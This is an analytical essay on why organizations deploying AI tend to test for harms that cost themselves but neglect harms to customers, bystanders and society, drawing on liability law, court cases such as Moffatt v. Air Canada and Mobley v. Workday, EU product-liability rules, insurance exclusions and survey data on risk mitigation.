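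The basic model makes simplifying assumptions, such as that wages are fixed and that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that relaxing these doesn't eliminate the problem. The model is about automation, not testing, but the same reasoning applies to any test whose benefit a firm has to share with its rivals. If a test costs $100,000 and would save ten similar lenders $500,000 in total, each lender gains only $50,000, so none will pay for it alone. They could split the bill, but each would do better if the other nine paid. Long-run interest therefore gives a company a fairly good reason to test for shared harms if it dominates its market, but a poor one if it is a small company among many.

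### What makes a harm easy to skip

Some harms to other people also harm the organization, as the data leak shows, so it helps to know which don't. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) divides the harms of AI into three kinds, using a biased face-recognition system as an example. Individual harm wrongfully sets back the interests of one person, such as a Black man whom the system misidentifies. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group. Societal harm sets back everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, so it affects even people whose faces the system never scans.

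Smuha is concerned that European law relies mainly on individuals to challenge harmful practices, which leaves societal harm poorly covered. Which of the three kinds of harm a risk falls under doesn't by itself predict whether a company will test for it, since a data leak is a collective harm and the lender tests for it. The obstacles that Smuha says keep people from acting are more useful for predicting what companies test.

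An organization faces consequences for a harm only if someone suffers enough to act, has some leverage over the organization, acts while its managers still care, and can show which system was responsible. There must also be some way to hold the organization accountable. If any of these conditions fails, it becomes easy to skip testing for that harm.

The first fails when the harm is spread thinly across many people. Smuha calls this the threshold problem, where each person's loss is too small to justify the cost of challenging it. A customer who loses $20 a year to slightly worse product advice won't hire a lawyer and probably won't change lenders.

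The second fails when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, because they have no business to take elsewhere, and customers may not act on their behalf. Smuha describes an egocentrism problem, in which a person accepts a practice in return for personal gain. Someone might agree to share data for a discount, and a company could then use that data to target somebody else who never agreed to anything.

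Delay also weakens the incentive to test. Smuha notes that societal harm often appears only long after people start using a system, when it is harder to connect the harm to the system. The managers who skipped the test may also have left by then, so the eventual consequences count for even less in their decision.

Harm can be hard to trace to one system even when it appears quickly. People often don't know that an AI system has affected them, let alone how, which Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem. There may also be too many possible causes: the parts of a system, the people in the organization that runs it, and all the other organizations that use something similar. Even a small system can cause this difficulty. According to *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022), societal harm can arise from the way a system interacts with others, such as advertisers and commercial media.

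The last condition fails when nobody has a legal claim. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* points out that harms from AI tend to affect many people at once, have unclear causes and lie partly in the future. These features make them hard to sue over.

These features overlap, and one alone is rarely enough for an organization to skip a risk. A leak of email addresses, for instance, does little harm to each person but still brings fines and lawsuits. When different lenders' decisions become more alike, the resulting harm has all five features. It is small for each applicant on average, falls on people who never become the lender's customers, and develops over years. No single lender's system causes it, and it is unclear whom an applicant could sue.

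### Five hard cases

Job loss fits the list badly. The harm is concentrated on the person who loses the job, it happens quickly, and the cause is often public. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. The harm stays with workers mostly because they usually have no legal claim against an employer for automating their work. The resulting loss of spending across the economy does fit the list.

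But Block already knew that people would lose their jobs, so it would be odd to say that it skipped a test. Kaminski complains that risk regulation usually starts from the premise that a technology will be used and covers only how to fix it. Tests of AI systems share this limitation. A test can show whether a system does the work badly, but here the harm comes from its doing the work well enough to replace people. An impact assessment could at least estimate how many people would lose their jobs and what would happen to them.

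Energy use has nearly all five features, since one lender's chatbot adds a tiny amount to emissions that affect everybody over decades. The lender does pay for electricity through the price of the AI service, so it has a reason to count its queries and use a smaller model where one will do. But it has no such reason to care whether the electricity came from coal or wind, unless the price differs. Energy use is also easier to measure than most societal harms, at least for whoever runs the data center. A deployer could ask its supplier for the figures, which would cost much less than most tests. Smuha takes environmental law as a model for AI partly because it provides for public monitoring and impact assessments without requiring anyone to prove a personal injury.

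Misinformation covers several different harms. If the lender's assistant tells a customer that a loan has no early-repayment fee when it does, one identifiable person loses money, has a record of the conversation and can complain. The lender will probably test for that. If a marketing firm's writing tool produces false health claims that spread under other people's names, the victims are strangers to the firm, and few will learn where the claims came from. To predict which tests a firm will skip, it therefore helps to ask who would believe the false statement and whether they could trace it. The category "misinformation" is too broad for such predictions, and a lender could truthfully say it had tested for misinformation after checking only what its assistant says about loan fees.

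Emotional dependence on a chatbot shows that the list is incomplete. The harm falls on a customer, it can be severe, and there is no doubt which chatbot was involved. It does develop slowly, and a dependent user may not complain or may not see the dependence as harm. More importantly, dependence can be profitable. A user who can't stop talking to a companion app keeps paying for it, so the company makes money from the harm until somebody sues or the story reaches the newspapers. Ranking harms by their cost to the company would put dependence at the very bottom, below harms that cost the company nothing. A company that sells companionship therefore has a strong reason not to look for it. The problem hardly matters for the lender's assistant, because few people grow attached to a chatbot that explains overdraft fees.

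Severe physical danger is a different case, because most offices have a good reason not to test for it. An assistant that summarizes meetings doesn't control machinery that could injure someone, so it would not be a sign of neglect if few offices tested for injury.

Physical injury, where it is a real danger, has none of the five features. A warehouse robot that injures a worker does immediate, serious harm to one person. Everyone knows which machine did it, and the worker will normally have a claim to compensation. The worker isn't a customer, but the company depends on its workers in other ways. Warehouses would therefore be expected to test for injuries much more often than offices do. If they do, the low figure for offices is not evidence about externalities. Looking only at organizations that face a given danger would also be a fair test of the whole argument. If the argument is right,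 tests for dialect should be rarer than tests for data leaks even among lenders whose customers write in several dialects. If the two are equally common, at least one of the premises is wrong.

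## The case for changing liability, insurance or the tester

If organizations skip tests for harms that cost them little, courts, regulators or insurers could make those harms cost them more. Deployers would still choose their own tests, but they would have a stronger financial reason to test for these harms. Another remedy is to have someone else do some of the testing, on the grounds that a single deployer can't see certain harms, however much it wants to find them.

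### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares letting victims sue with setting safety rules in advance as ways for society to control a risky activity. The better choice depends on whether the company or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

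Knowledge and running costs usually favor liability. A hospital tends to know more about its chatbot than an official does, and courts spend money on a case only when somebody sues, while inspectors cost money every year. The other two conditions, the organization's chance of having to pay and its ability to pay, can favor rules. A harm *h* costs the organization roughly *q* × min(*h*, *A*) in court, where *q* is that chance and *A* is everything it owns. If a start-up with $2 million could cause a $10 million injury and has a 50% chance of having to pay for it, the injury would cost it $1 million on average. That is a tenth of the harm, so the start-up has far too little reason to prevent it.

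Liability works fairly well when an injury can be traced to its cause. If a hospital's chatbot tells a patient to double a dose and the patient ends up in intensive care, the conversation is on record, the patient has a strong reason to sue, and the defendant can probably pay. The hospital also knows better than any regulator which patients use the chatbot and for what.

When different lenders' decisions grow alike, nearly every condition for relying on liability fails. Lenders usually know more than a regulator, but no lender can see this pattern in its own records, and a regulator that collected data from all of them would know more. An applicant who can't borrow anywhere has nobody obvious to sue. Rules set in advance look better here, but only if the regulator can work out what to require.

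The harm to people who write in a dialect lies somewhere in between. In the lender example, 30,000 customers lose $100 each. If each separate lawsuit cost $1,000 in total across everyone involved, it would take $30 million to recover $3 million. A single claim on behalf of all the customers could be worth bringing.

In a working-paper version of the article, Shavell concluded that liability should be the main control on typical accidents, but that significant hazards to health or the environment also need direct constraints. Shavell (1983) found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that either liability or regulation could be the better method, but that using both is generally better. For AI, that could mean requiring a short list of tests from every deployer, while the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier ones to do more.

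### What a larger share does to the lender's list

The lender bears about 5% of the $3.0 million harm to dialect speakers, or $0.15 million a year. Suppose a new law let lawyers bring one claim for all of them, with a 35% chance of recovering the full amount. The lender's expected cost would rise to $1.05 million. That is more than it stands to lose from wrong account information ($0.9 million) or an abusive reply ($0.8 million), so the dialect test would replace the test for abusive replies in the top three. The lender's three tests would then cover 52% of the harm to everyone, up from 30%. Fines of the same expected size would have the same effect, and they don't depend on customers noticing their losses.

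Much smaller changes can matter if the lender is free to buy every test that pays for itself. The test for slightly worse product advice costs $100,000 and saves the lender $90,000. If the lender's share of that harm rose from 5% to 6%, the test would save it $108,000 and be worth buying.

Even if a legislature tripled the damages for every existing claim, lenders would still pay nothing for making increasingly similar decisions, because that similarity gives no one a claim. A regulator could in principle fine lenders without waiting for a victim, but it would first need data from all of them to work out how much each had contributed to the similarity.

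A higher cost also gives organizations a reason to lower it by means other than testing. The lender might add a disclaimer, or send everyone who writes in the dialect to a telephone line with a 40-minute wait. It could report either as mitigation, but neither would measure how often the assistant gets their questions wrong.

### What the courts have decided

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a traceable harm. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt to the effect that a customer could book a flight and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterward. Another page of the website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages,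 or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Moffatt had a screenshot of the advice, could bring the claim to a tribunal for C$125 without a lawyer, and faced a defendant that could easily pay. Even so, an airline would have to lose about 123 such cases before the awards alone covered the cost of a C$100,000 chatbot test. Many other customers would have given up or accepted the C$200 coupon that Air Canada said it had offered. Bad publicity and the cost of handling complaints are probably better reasons for an airline to test than the award. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but it did not say what tests would have been reasonable.

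*Mobley v. Workday* is closer to the dialect case, and much harder to prove. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. What he describes resembles the letting agency's citywide lockout, with employers in place of landlords, but he can sue because he alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. Someone the same software rejected everywhere because of an odd job title would probably have no claim.

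In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue on the theory that employers had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to Workday, which could make it liable as their agent. At the hearing, the court had asked about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin wrote that it appeared nobody would be liable in that situation unless the vendor was.

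The same example suggests how liability can discourage testing. If a company is liable only for bias it knows about, a test that finds bias can create the liability, so its managers may prefer not to test. This is less of a problem for claims that don't require intent, such as a claim that a neutral-looking practice shuts out one group without good reason. (Mobley brought both kinds of claim.) But even then, a test report may become evidence against the company that commissioned it.

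No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. In June 2026, Judge Lin allowed further claims under California law and federal disability law to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday calls the claims false and says it rigorously tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups. Supporters of liability expect lawsuits to prompt such tests, so it would be useful to know whether this one prompted any of Workday's.

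More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to stop them from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of them, and that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear these arguments on March 9, 2027. If Workday succeeds, even 15,000 people with lawyers may be unable to connect what happened to them with a particular system. Most applicants never sue, and experts cited by Claims Journal think such lawsuits are rare partly because applicants often don't know that an employer used AI.

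### What European law will cover

The European Commission tried to make this kind of connection easier to prove. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let courts presume in some cases that an AI system had caused the damage, unless the defendant showed otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's page on the proposal, *AI liability directive*. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would drop the directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). It officially withdrew the proposal that October.

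Members of the European Parliament were arguing about AI liability again a year later, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, said the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. Parts of the Act are not yet in force.

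The European Parliament and Council did pass a different law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), which counts software as a product and covers products that go on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link if it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. They can also order the manufacturer to hand over evidence, and if it doesn't, they must presume a defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

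The directive largely removes the advantage of not testing. A manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but that standard is objective, so never having run the test is not a defense.

For most deployers, though, the directive changes less than this suggests. It makes manufacturers liable, and a deployer counts as one only in certain cases, such as when it develops the software for its own use, presents the product as its own or substantially modifies it. The directive also covers only death, injury, property damage and data loss. The September 2024 text of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) states that purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination "should not by themselves trigger liability", though victims can still claim under other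 laws.

The directive would not normally cover any of the lender's six risks. It would cover the overdose, and it might cover emotional dependence on a companion app, because it counts medically recognized damage to psychological health as injury. That could matter a great deal to a company that profits from the dependence. Otherwise, the directive mostly raises the cost of physical harm, which organizations already had the best reasons to test for.

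### What insurers will and won't pay for

Insurance can weaken the effect of liability, because a fully insured deployer loses little when somebody sues. It can also strengthen that effect if the insurer charges less for systems that have passed a test, or refuses to cover systems that haven't.

Many US insurers can also exclude AI from their coverage. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced forms that exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies, the basic policies that protect a business when it injures other people or damages their property. The definition covers any system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text, images and code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That clearly includes the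 lender's assistant, but lawyers could dispute whether a sepsis score is a "response".

The exclusion is optional, and other policies, such as those for cyberattacks or professional errors, may still cover some AI losses (Jones Day, *AEye on Coverage*, 2026). In July it was unclear how widely insurers would use AI exclusions (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). By September thousands of policies carried Verisk's exclusion (Rosanes, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, 2026). But most insurers' wording still did not mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute, according to another article by Rosanes (*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, 2026). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty"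 (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

An insurance exclusion puts the cost of a failure on the deployer, which should make a large company more careful. A small company may be unable to pay, which leaves victims without compensation and gives the company less reason to test than the size of the harm would suggest. A blanket exclusion also does not reward testing, since a deployer that has checked its chatbot thoroughly loses its cover along with everyone else.

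Some specialist insurance is tied to particular tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links insurance for AI agents to its own standard, AIUC-1, which calls for outside testing for harmful replies, false statements and unsafe use of tools. Such conditions could spread good practice faster than legislation, because an insurer can change its requirements when it renews a policy.

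But liability insurance only covers what the client would otherwise have to pay. If dialect speakers never sue the lender, its insurer has no more reason than the lender to ask for a dialect test. Insurers do have the advantage of seeing many clients at once. An insurer that covered forty letting agencies that use the same model might well pay for one good test of it, because a single fault could lead to forty claims. But the insurer would not worry about all forty agencies turning away the same family, because the family has nobody to sue.

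### Giving the tests to somebody else

Supporters of the other position start from that last case. They would move some tests to the developer, independent evaluators or a public body, because these organizations can see many uses of the same system and spread the cost of a test across those uses.

Each of the ten lenders would gain $50,000 from a $100,000 test, so none would buy it alone. A supplier that served all ten could run the test once and add $10,000 to each lender's bill.

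Pooling data can also expose faults that a single agency might be unable to detect. Suppose the letting agency's model approves 50% of most applicants but only 40% of those with foreign names. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in real decisions, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 390 applicants in each group. An agency with 100 foreign-named applicants a year would need almost four years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then. Forty such agencies together would have enough applicants in about five weeks. A single agency could get an answer sooner by submitting invented applications that differ only in the name, but this wouldn't show whether real families are being turned away across the city.

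The main proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 for regulating frontier AI (the most capable models) also target developers. Such rules fit the lender's problem poorly, because a model can be safe enough to release and still serve one lender's dialect speakers badly.

Moving the tests to another organization does not by itself give it a reason to test for neglected risks. A developer may rank risks by its own exposure, much as a deployer does. It could even have a reason not to check whether its customers' lending decisions are becoming more alike, because the obvious remedy is for some of those customers to buy from a rival. An independent evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract may be reluctant to report bad news. A public body has no sales to protect, but it may focus on risks that could embarrass it. Liability would help here too. If Workday can be liable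 as its customers' agent, it bears part of the cost of a biased tool, and it can test on behalf of the more than 11,500 organizations that it says use its software.

A single tester also repeats its mistakes for every agency it serves. If one evaluator tests for forty agencies and leaves out disabled applicants, none of the agencies' systems is tested on them. If the agencies each chose their own tests, some would probably think of a risk that the others missed.

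### The missing context, and how to divide the work

The main objection to outside testing is that the testers don't know how an organization will use the system. Epic, for instance, could not have set its sepsis model's alarm threshold for each hospital by testing at headquarters. An outside evaluator might also approve a chatbot's answer to "Should I buy SPY today?" without knowing that the chatbot belongs to a brokerage.

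Supporters can reply that different organizations can run different tests. The supplier could test once how well the model understands various dialects and publish the results and test conditions. The lender would then need only a smaller test with its own instructions, account data and customers' real questions. That might cost $20,000 instead of $100,000, easily justified by the $150,000 a year that the harm now costs the lender. A financial regulator could collect decisions from all the lenders to see whether the same people were being refused everywhere.

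This reply seems right for most risks, but it depends on the parties sharing information. The lender can't build on the supplier's test if the supplier reports only an average over all English speakers. The supplier may never learn that the lender has added an instruction to keep answers under 30 words, which could make the model drop an explanation that a confused customer needs. Somebody also has to write down who tests what, or the lender and the supplier will each assume the other has tested dialects.

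The regulator's part is the hardest to arrange by contract. Lenders have no reason to share their decisions with a common tester, and some would worry about privacy law or helping their competitors. A regulator would probably need legal power to demand the records, including those of rejected applicants, and a way to match the same person across lenders' files.

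## What surveys show organizations act on and leave aside

Remedies like these are worthwhile only if organizations neglect harms that do the organizations themselves little damage. The broadest evidence comes from surveys, many by the consultancy McKinsey, that mostly cover how organizations mitigate risks rather than whether they test for them. The main exception is a national survey in which US hospitals reported directly whether they had evaluated their models.

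### Fifteen risks, and how many organizations act on each

The most detailed figures come from McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organizations between December 2025 and January 2026. The people who answered were responsible for AI governance, risk management or AI investment, or had expertise in them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, breaks the answers down by risk. It gives the share of respondents who considered each of fifteen risks relevant, and the share whose organizations were actively mitigating it. (The AI Index ran the survey jointly with McKinsey. It labels the results 2025 and notes that they exclude China.)

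| Risk | Relevant (%) | Mitigated (%) | Mitigated as % of relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74 | 71 | 96 |
| Cybersecurity | 72 | 61 | 85 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63 | 53 | 84 |
| Privacy | 54 | 44 | 81 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51 | 40 | 78 |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44 | 29 | 66 |
| Organizational reputation | 37 | 29 | 78 |
| Explainability | 36 | 23 | 64 |
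| Equity and fairness | 30 | 22 | 73 |
| Resource misuse | 27 | 18 | 67 |
| Workforce displacement | 16 | 11 | 69 |
| Environmental impact | 14 | 6 | 43 |
| National security | 12 | 6 | 50 |
| Physical safety | 7 | 5 | 71 |
| Political stability | 4 | 3 | 75 |

The last column only approximates the share of organizations that act on a risk they consider relevant. In the previous year's survey, 9% were mitigating risks to physical safety but only 6% considered those risks relevant, so some organizations were mitigating a risk they didn't consider relevant. Because the percentages are rounded, the true ratio for political stability, at the bottom of the table, could also be anywhere from 56% to 100%.

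The order broadly fits the argument that organizations pay most attention to the risks they are exposed to. Six of the risks threaten the organization fairly directly: inaccuracy, cybersecurity, compliance, privacy, intellectual property and reputation. On average, 50% of respondents said their organizations were mitigating a given risk in this group. The average is 9% for another six that mostly harm other people: unfairness, job displacement, environmental damage, and threats to national security, physical safety and political stability. This grouping is a judgment, and some risks belong partly in both groups. An unfair hiring tool, for example, harms applicants but can also expose the organization to a lawsuit.

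Most of the difference between the two groups comes from whether respondents consider the risks relevant. On average, 58.5% considered a risk in the first group relevant, compared with 13.8% for the second. Among risks considered relevant, the mitigation rates are much closer, at 85% for the first group and 64% for the second.

Of every 100 respondents, 78 reported no active mitigation of fairness risks. If everyone who acted on fairness also considered it relevant, then 70 of those 78 did not consider it relevant, and the other 8 considered it relevant but did not act on it.

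McKinsey emphasizes the second, smaller loss, reporting that mitigation lags behind awareness for almost every risk. It singles out intellectual property and privacy, where the gaps are 11 and 10 percentage points, but the gap for unintended actions is 15. More importantly, this measure makes the most neglected risks look well handled. Political stability has a gap of one point because hardly anybody considered it relevant. A company that used these gaps to find risks it had overlooked would therefore focus on the ones it already worries about.

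### Whether an "irrelevant" risk is one that can't happen

The word "relevant" could mean at least two things in these answers. A respondent might think the organization's AI could not cause the harm, which is a good reason to skip a test, or that the harm would not matter much to the organization, which is the neglect that critics describe.

Physical safety is probably an example of the first, because much of the AI in companies is office software. *The state of AI in 2026*, a more recent McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026), found that companies most often reported using AI agents at scale in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Few of those agents could hurt anyone physically. National security and political stability are similar, because office software such as a payroll assistant is unlikely to threaten either.

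Without these three, the remaining risks to other people are unfairness, job displacement and environmental damage. On average, 20% of respondents considered each one relevant and 13% were mitigating it. These averages are still far below those for risks to the organization, so harmless uses of AI can't easily explain the whole difference.

Every AI system uses electricity, yet 86% of respondents did not call environmental impact a relevant risk. This makes it harder to accept the innocent explanation that the risk did not apply to them. Some may have recognized that their AI did some damage but judged their share trivial.

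Job displacement offers a better test, because another survey asked the same people whether they expected it and whether their organizations were mitigating it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,993 people at all levels of organizations in 105 countries in June and July 2025. Of the 1,753 whose organizations regularly used AI, 32% expected it to shrink their own organization's workforce by at least 3% in the following year. Only about 14% said their organizations were working to mitigate workforce displacement. Even if all of that 14% expected cuts, more than half of the people expecting cuts reported no mitigation, though they can't have thought displacement was impossible.

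Some of them may have expected the cuts to come from retirements, which would displace nobody. The expectations also turned out to be too high. A year later, Tinkoff and colleagues found that only 14% of respondents at organizations using AI reported an overall decline in staff to which AI had contributed. But nobody knew that in mid-2025, so it can't explain why so few organizations were preparing. The more likely explanation is that many managers count a smaller payroll as a benefit. This is fairly good evidence that organizations can foresee a harm to other people and still not treat it as a risk. It is weaker evidence about testing, because employers know without a test whether they plan to cut jobs.

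### Experience, skills and money

Organizations might also act on the risks that have already caused them trouble. McKinsey found that respondents were more likely to say their organizations mitigated a risk if those organizations had suffered consequences from it. Fifty-one percent reported at least one negative consequence of AI, and nearly a third reported one from inaccuracy, the risk that organizations most often mitigated.

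Organizations may be learning from their mistakes, but they can learn only from failures they hear about, and they are much more likely to hear about those that hurt their own customers or operations. A lender soon finds out that its assistant has quoted the wrong fee, because the customer complains, but it may never find out that it has turned away the same people as every other lender. Learning from experience could therefore lead organizations to neglect the same risks as ranking them by cost would. The cause may also run the other way, since a company that works on a risk is more likely to notice its consequences.

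But organizations don't always act on problems they have experienced. Problems with explainability, meaning that nobody can say why a system gave a particular answer, were the second most common negative consequence, yet explainability was not among the risks that organizations most often mitigated. It may be hard to fix. Companies have had security teams and accuracy checks for decades, and information security is the department most often responsible for AI governance, but fairness has no equally settled method. Stanford HAI counts fairness among the hardest aspects of responsible AI to measure, because a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one.

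A lack of skills and money also holds organizations back. In the survey of about 500 organizations, 59% named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI practices, 48% named limited resources or budgets, and only 14% named a lack of support from executives. Earlier, in *The state of AI in 2021* (2021), respondents whose companies weren't mitigating all relevant risks most often said they lacked the capacity to cover the full range.

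These answers support the premise that organizations run out of money before they can act on every risk. But a shortage of money does not explain which risks they drop. If they dropped risks at random, they would act on fairness and environmental risks about as often as on cybersecurity. "We lacked capacity" is also an easy answer to give, and a company that spends its limited budget on protecting its trade secrets rather than its job applicants is still choosing which risks to address.

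### An earlier survey that fits less well

An earlier survey partly contradicts the idea that organizations care most about risks to themselves. For *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), Reuel, Connolly and colleagues surveyed senior executives at 1,000 large companies in 20 countries in February and March 2024. When the executives picked the AI risks relevant to their organizations, 51% chose privacy and data governance, 47% cybersecurity and 45% reliability. These top three risks resemble McKinsey's results.

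But only 26% picked risks to the brand and 12% picked organizational or business risks, both below environmental risks (30%) and fairness (29%). If executives chose risks only by what they would cost the company, business risk should not have ranked near the bottom. In McKinsey's survey, too, the share calling reputation relevant fell from 45% to 37% in a year.

One possible explanation is that these lists mix causes with consequences. A data leak can damage a company's brand, so an executive worried about the brand may tick "privacy" but not "brand". This would reconcile the results with the exposure argument, but it would also make the argument harder to refute, because almost any answer could then reflect a worry about reputation. It is safer to treat a low figure for "reputation" as weak evidence of how much organizations care about their reputations. The surveys also don't show whether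 organizations that choose "privacy" are worried about being fined or about the people whose data might leak.

The share of respondents who considered environmental risk relevant was also about twice as high in Reuel and colleagues' survey as in McKinsey's, where it was 16% and then 14%. Reuel and colleagues excluded smaller companies and focused on those that had identified AI risks or expected regulation within five years, so their executives may have been unusually attentive to risk. The surveys also listed different risks and used different wording. Whatever the reason, the percentage for any one risk depends heavily on who runs the survey and how they ask.

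Organizations may also call a risk irrelevant because they think someone else is responsible for it. In the survey, 88% of organizations thought the developers of the underlying models, not the organizations that use them, were responsible for mitigating the risks of generative AI. Executives who believe this could recognize a harm as serious and still leave it off their own list. Fairness would be a poor risk to leave to developers, because an employer's own instructions and documents can change how a model treats applicants.

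Reuel and colleagues also asked how fully companies had adopted particular measures, including red teaming, bias mitigation, defenses against attacks and estimates of how uncertain a model's output is. Executives answered only about risks they had already called relevant. Each measure scored 100 if the company had put it fully into operation and 0 otherwise, and a company's overall score was the average. The mean was about 35, so companies had fully adopted about a third of the relevant measures on average. Because the score combines tests with other measures, a company could score 35 whether it did a lot of red teaming or none.

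Companies that named more risks tended to have lower scores. Limited capacity could explain this, because a fixed budget covers a smaller part of a longer list. The scoring method would also produce part of this pattern, because a company that honestly names ten risks is scored on many more measures than one that names two. Ranking companies by such a score would give them a reason to keep their lists short.

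### Whether attention to fairness is falling

The share of organizations mitigating risks to fairness fell from 29% to 22% in the year before the latest AI trust survey, while the share considering them relevant fell from 34% to 30%. Over the same period, the share mitigating inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%. This pattern is consistent with organizations concentrating on fewer, more costly risks as their use of AI grows.

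The two waves had different samples, however. The earlier one covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, according to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, while the later one covered about 500 organizations. If both samples were random, the margin of error on the seven-point fall would be about five points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. But neither sample was necessarily random, and a change in the mix of industries or countries could have moved the figure by several points.

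The US government turned against both diversity programs and climate policy in 2025, yet mitigation of environmental impact rose from 4% to 6%. That rise is too small to mean much, but it doesn't support a political explanation for the fall.

McKinsey's broader mid-2025 survey put the share mitigating fairness risks at about a fifth, close to the 22% that the specialists reported a few months later. These similar figures support the current level fairly well, but it is much less clear whether the share has really fallen.

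Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 respondents in 97 countries in May and June 2026. The shares working to mitigate each risk ranged from less than a tenth to more than half. The survey also compared "high performers", the 6% of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of their organization's operating profit and said it had brought significant value, with everyone else. The high performers were managing more risks. The two largest reported differences were in preventing attackers from using AI to exploit technical vulnerabilities and in preventing unauthorized or unintended actions by AI systems. Both risks mainly threaten the company itself. With only 92 high performers, though, this is weak evidence of where better-run organizations direct their additional effort.

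### Hospitals, where a survey measured testing

Hospital data provide better evidence because the survey question was about evaluation rather than mitigation in general. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had used data from their own health system to evaluate them for accuracy, but only 44% had done so for bias. This 17-point gap is similar to the 14-point gap in the 2024 figures on machine learning in hospital record systems, although the two analyses may not be comparable enough to show a trend.

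Hospitals with more resources were more likely to report local evaluation. Nong and colleagues found higher rates among hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had developed their own models. A small independent hospital that buys its models may have nobody on staff who can evaluate them, and its patients then depend on the supplier's tests. The results of those tests may not apply at another hospital, as the differing alarm thresholds for Epic's sepsis model show.

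Cost is a weaker explanation for why a hospital would check a model's accuracy but not its bias. Once the hospital has compared the model's predictions with what happened to its patients, it can split the results by sex or race at little additional cost, provided its records contain that information. But a small hospital may have too few patients for a meaningful comparison. Suppose it has scores for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom belong to an ethnic minority, and 6% of patients develop sepsis. At that rate, the minority group would have about three cases. If the model missed one, the hospital couldn't tell whether the cause was bias or chance. A hospital in a large system can pool its cases with others, which may be one reason hospitals in such systems were more likely to evaluate their models.

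Legal exposure could also explain the gap, because a missed case of sepsis is easier to sue over than slightly worse predictions for a whole group. The hospital figures can't separate this explanation from the statistical one. Comparing only hospitals with plenty of patients in every group would help, because small numbers could not explain a gap that remained there.

Still, the gap in hospitals is much smaller than the one in McKinsey's survey, where 71% mitigated inaccuracy and 22% mitigated unfairness. The comparison is rough because the two surveys measured different things in different organizations. The gap may be smaller in hospitals because a model that ranks patients by risk could obviously treat some groups worse than others, so few hospitals can dismiss fairness as irrelevant. That would fit the earlier finding that neglect usually begins when an organization judges a risk irrelevant.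 Hospitals also have professional duties to the people their models affect, which a company screening job applicants usually lacks.

Even these answers don't show how good the tests were, since a hospital that had compared a model's performance only between men and women could truthfully report that it had tested for bias.

### What companies tell investors

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues studied US companies' annual reports and found that legal and competitive risks came up most often, with growing attention to cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI. Many of the disclosures were generic or gave little detail about mitigation.

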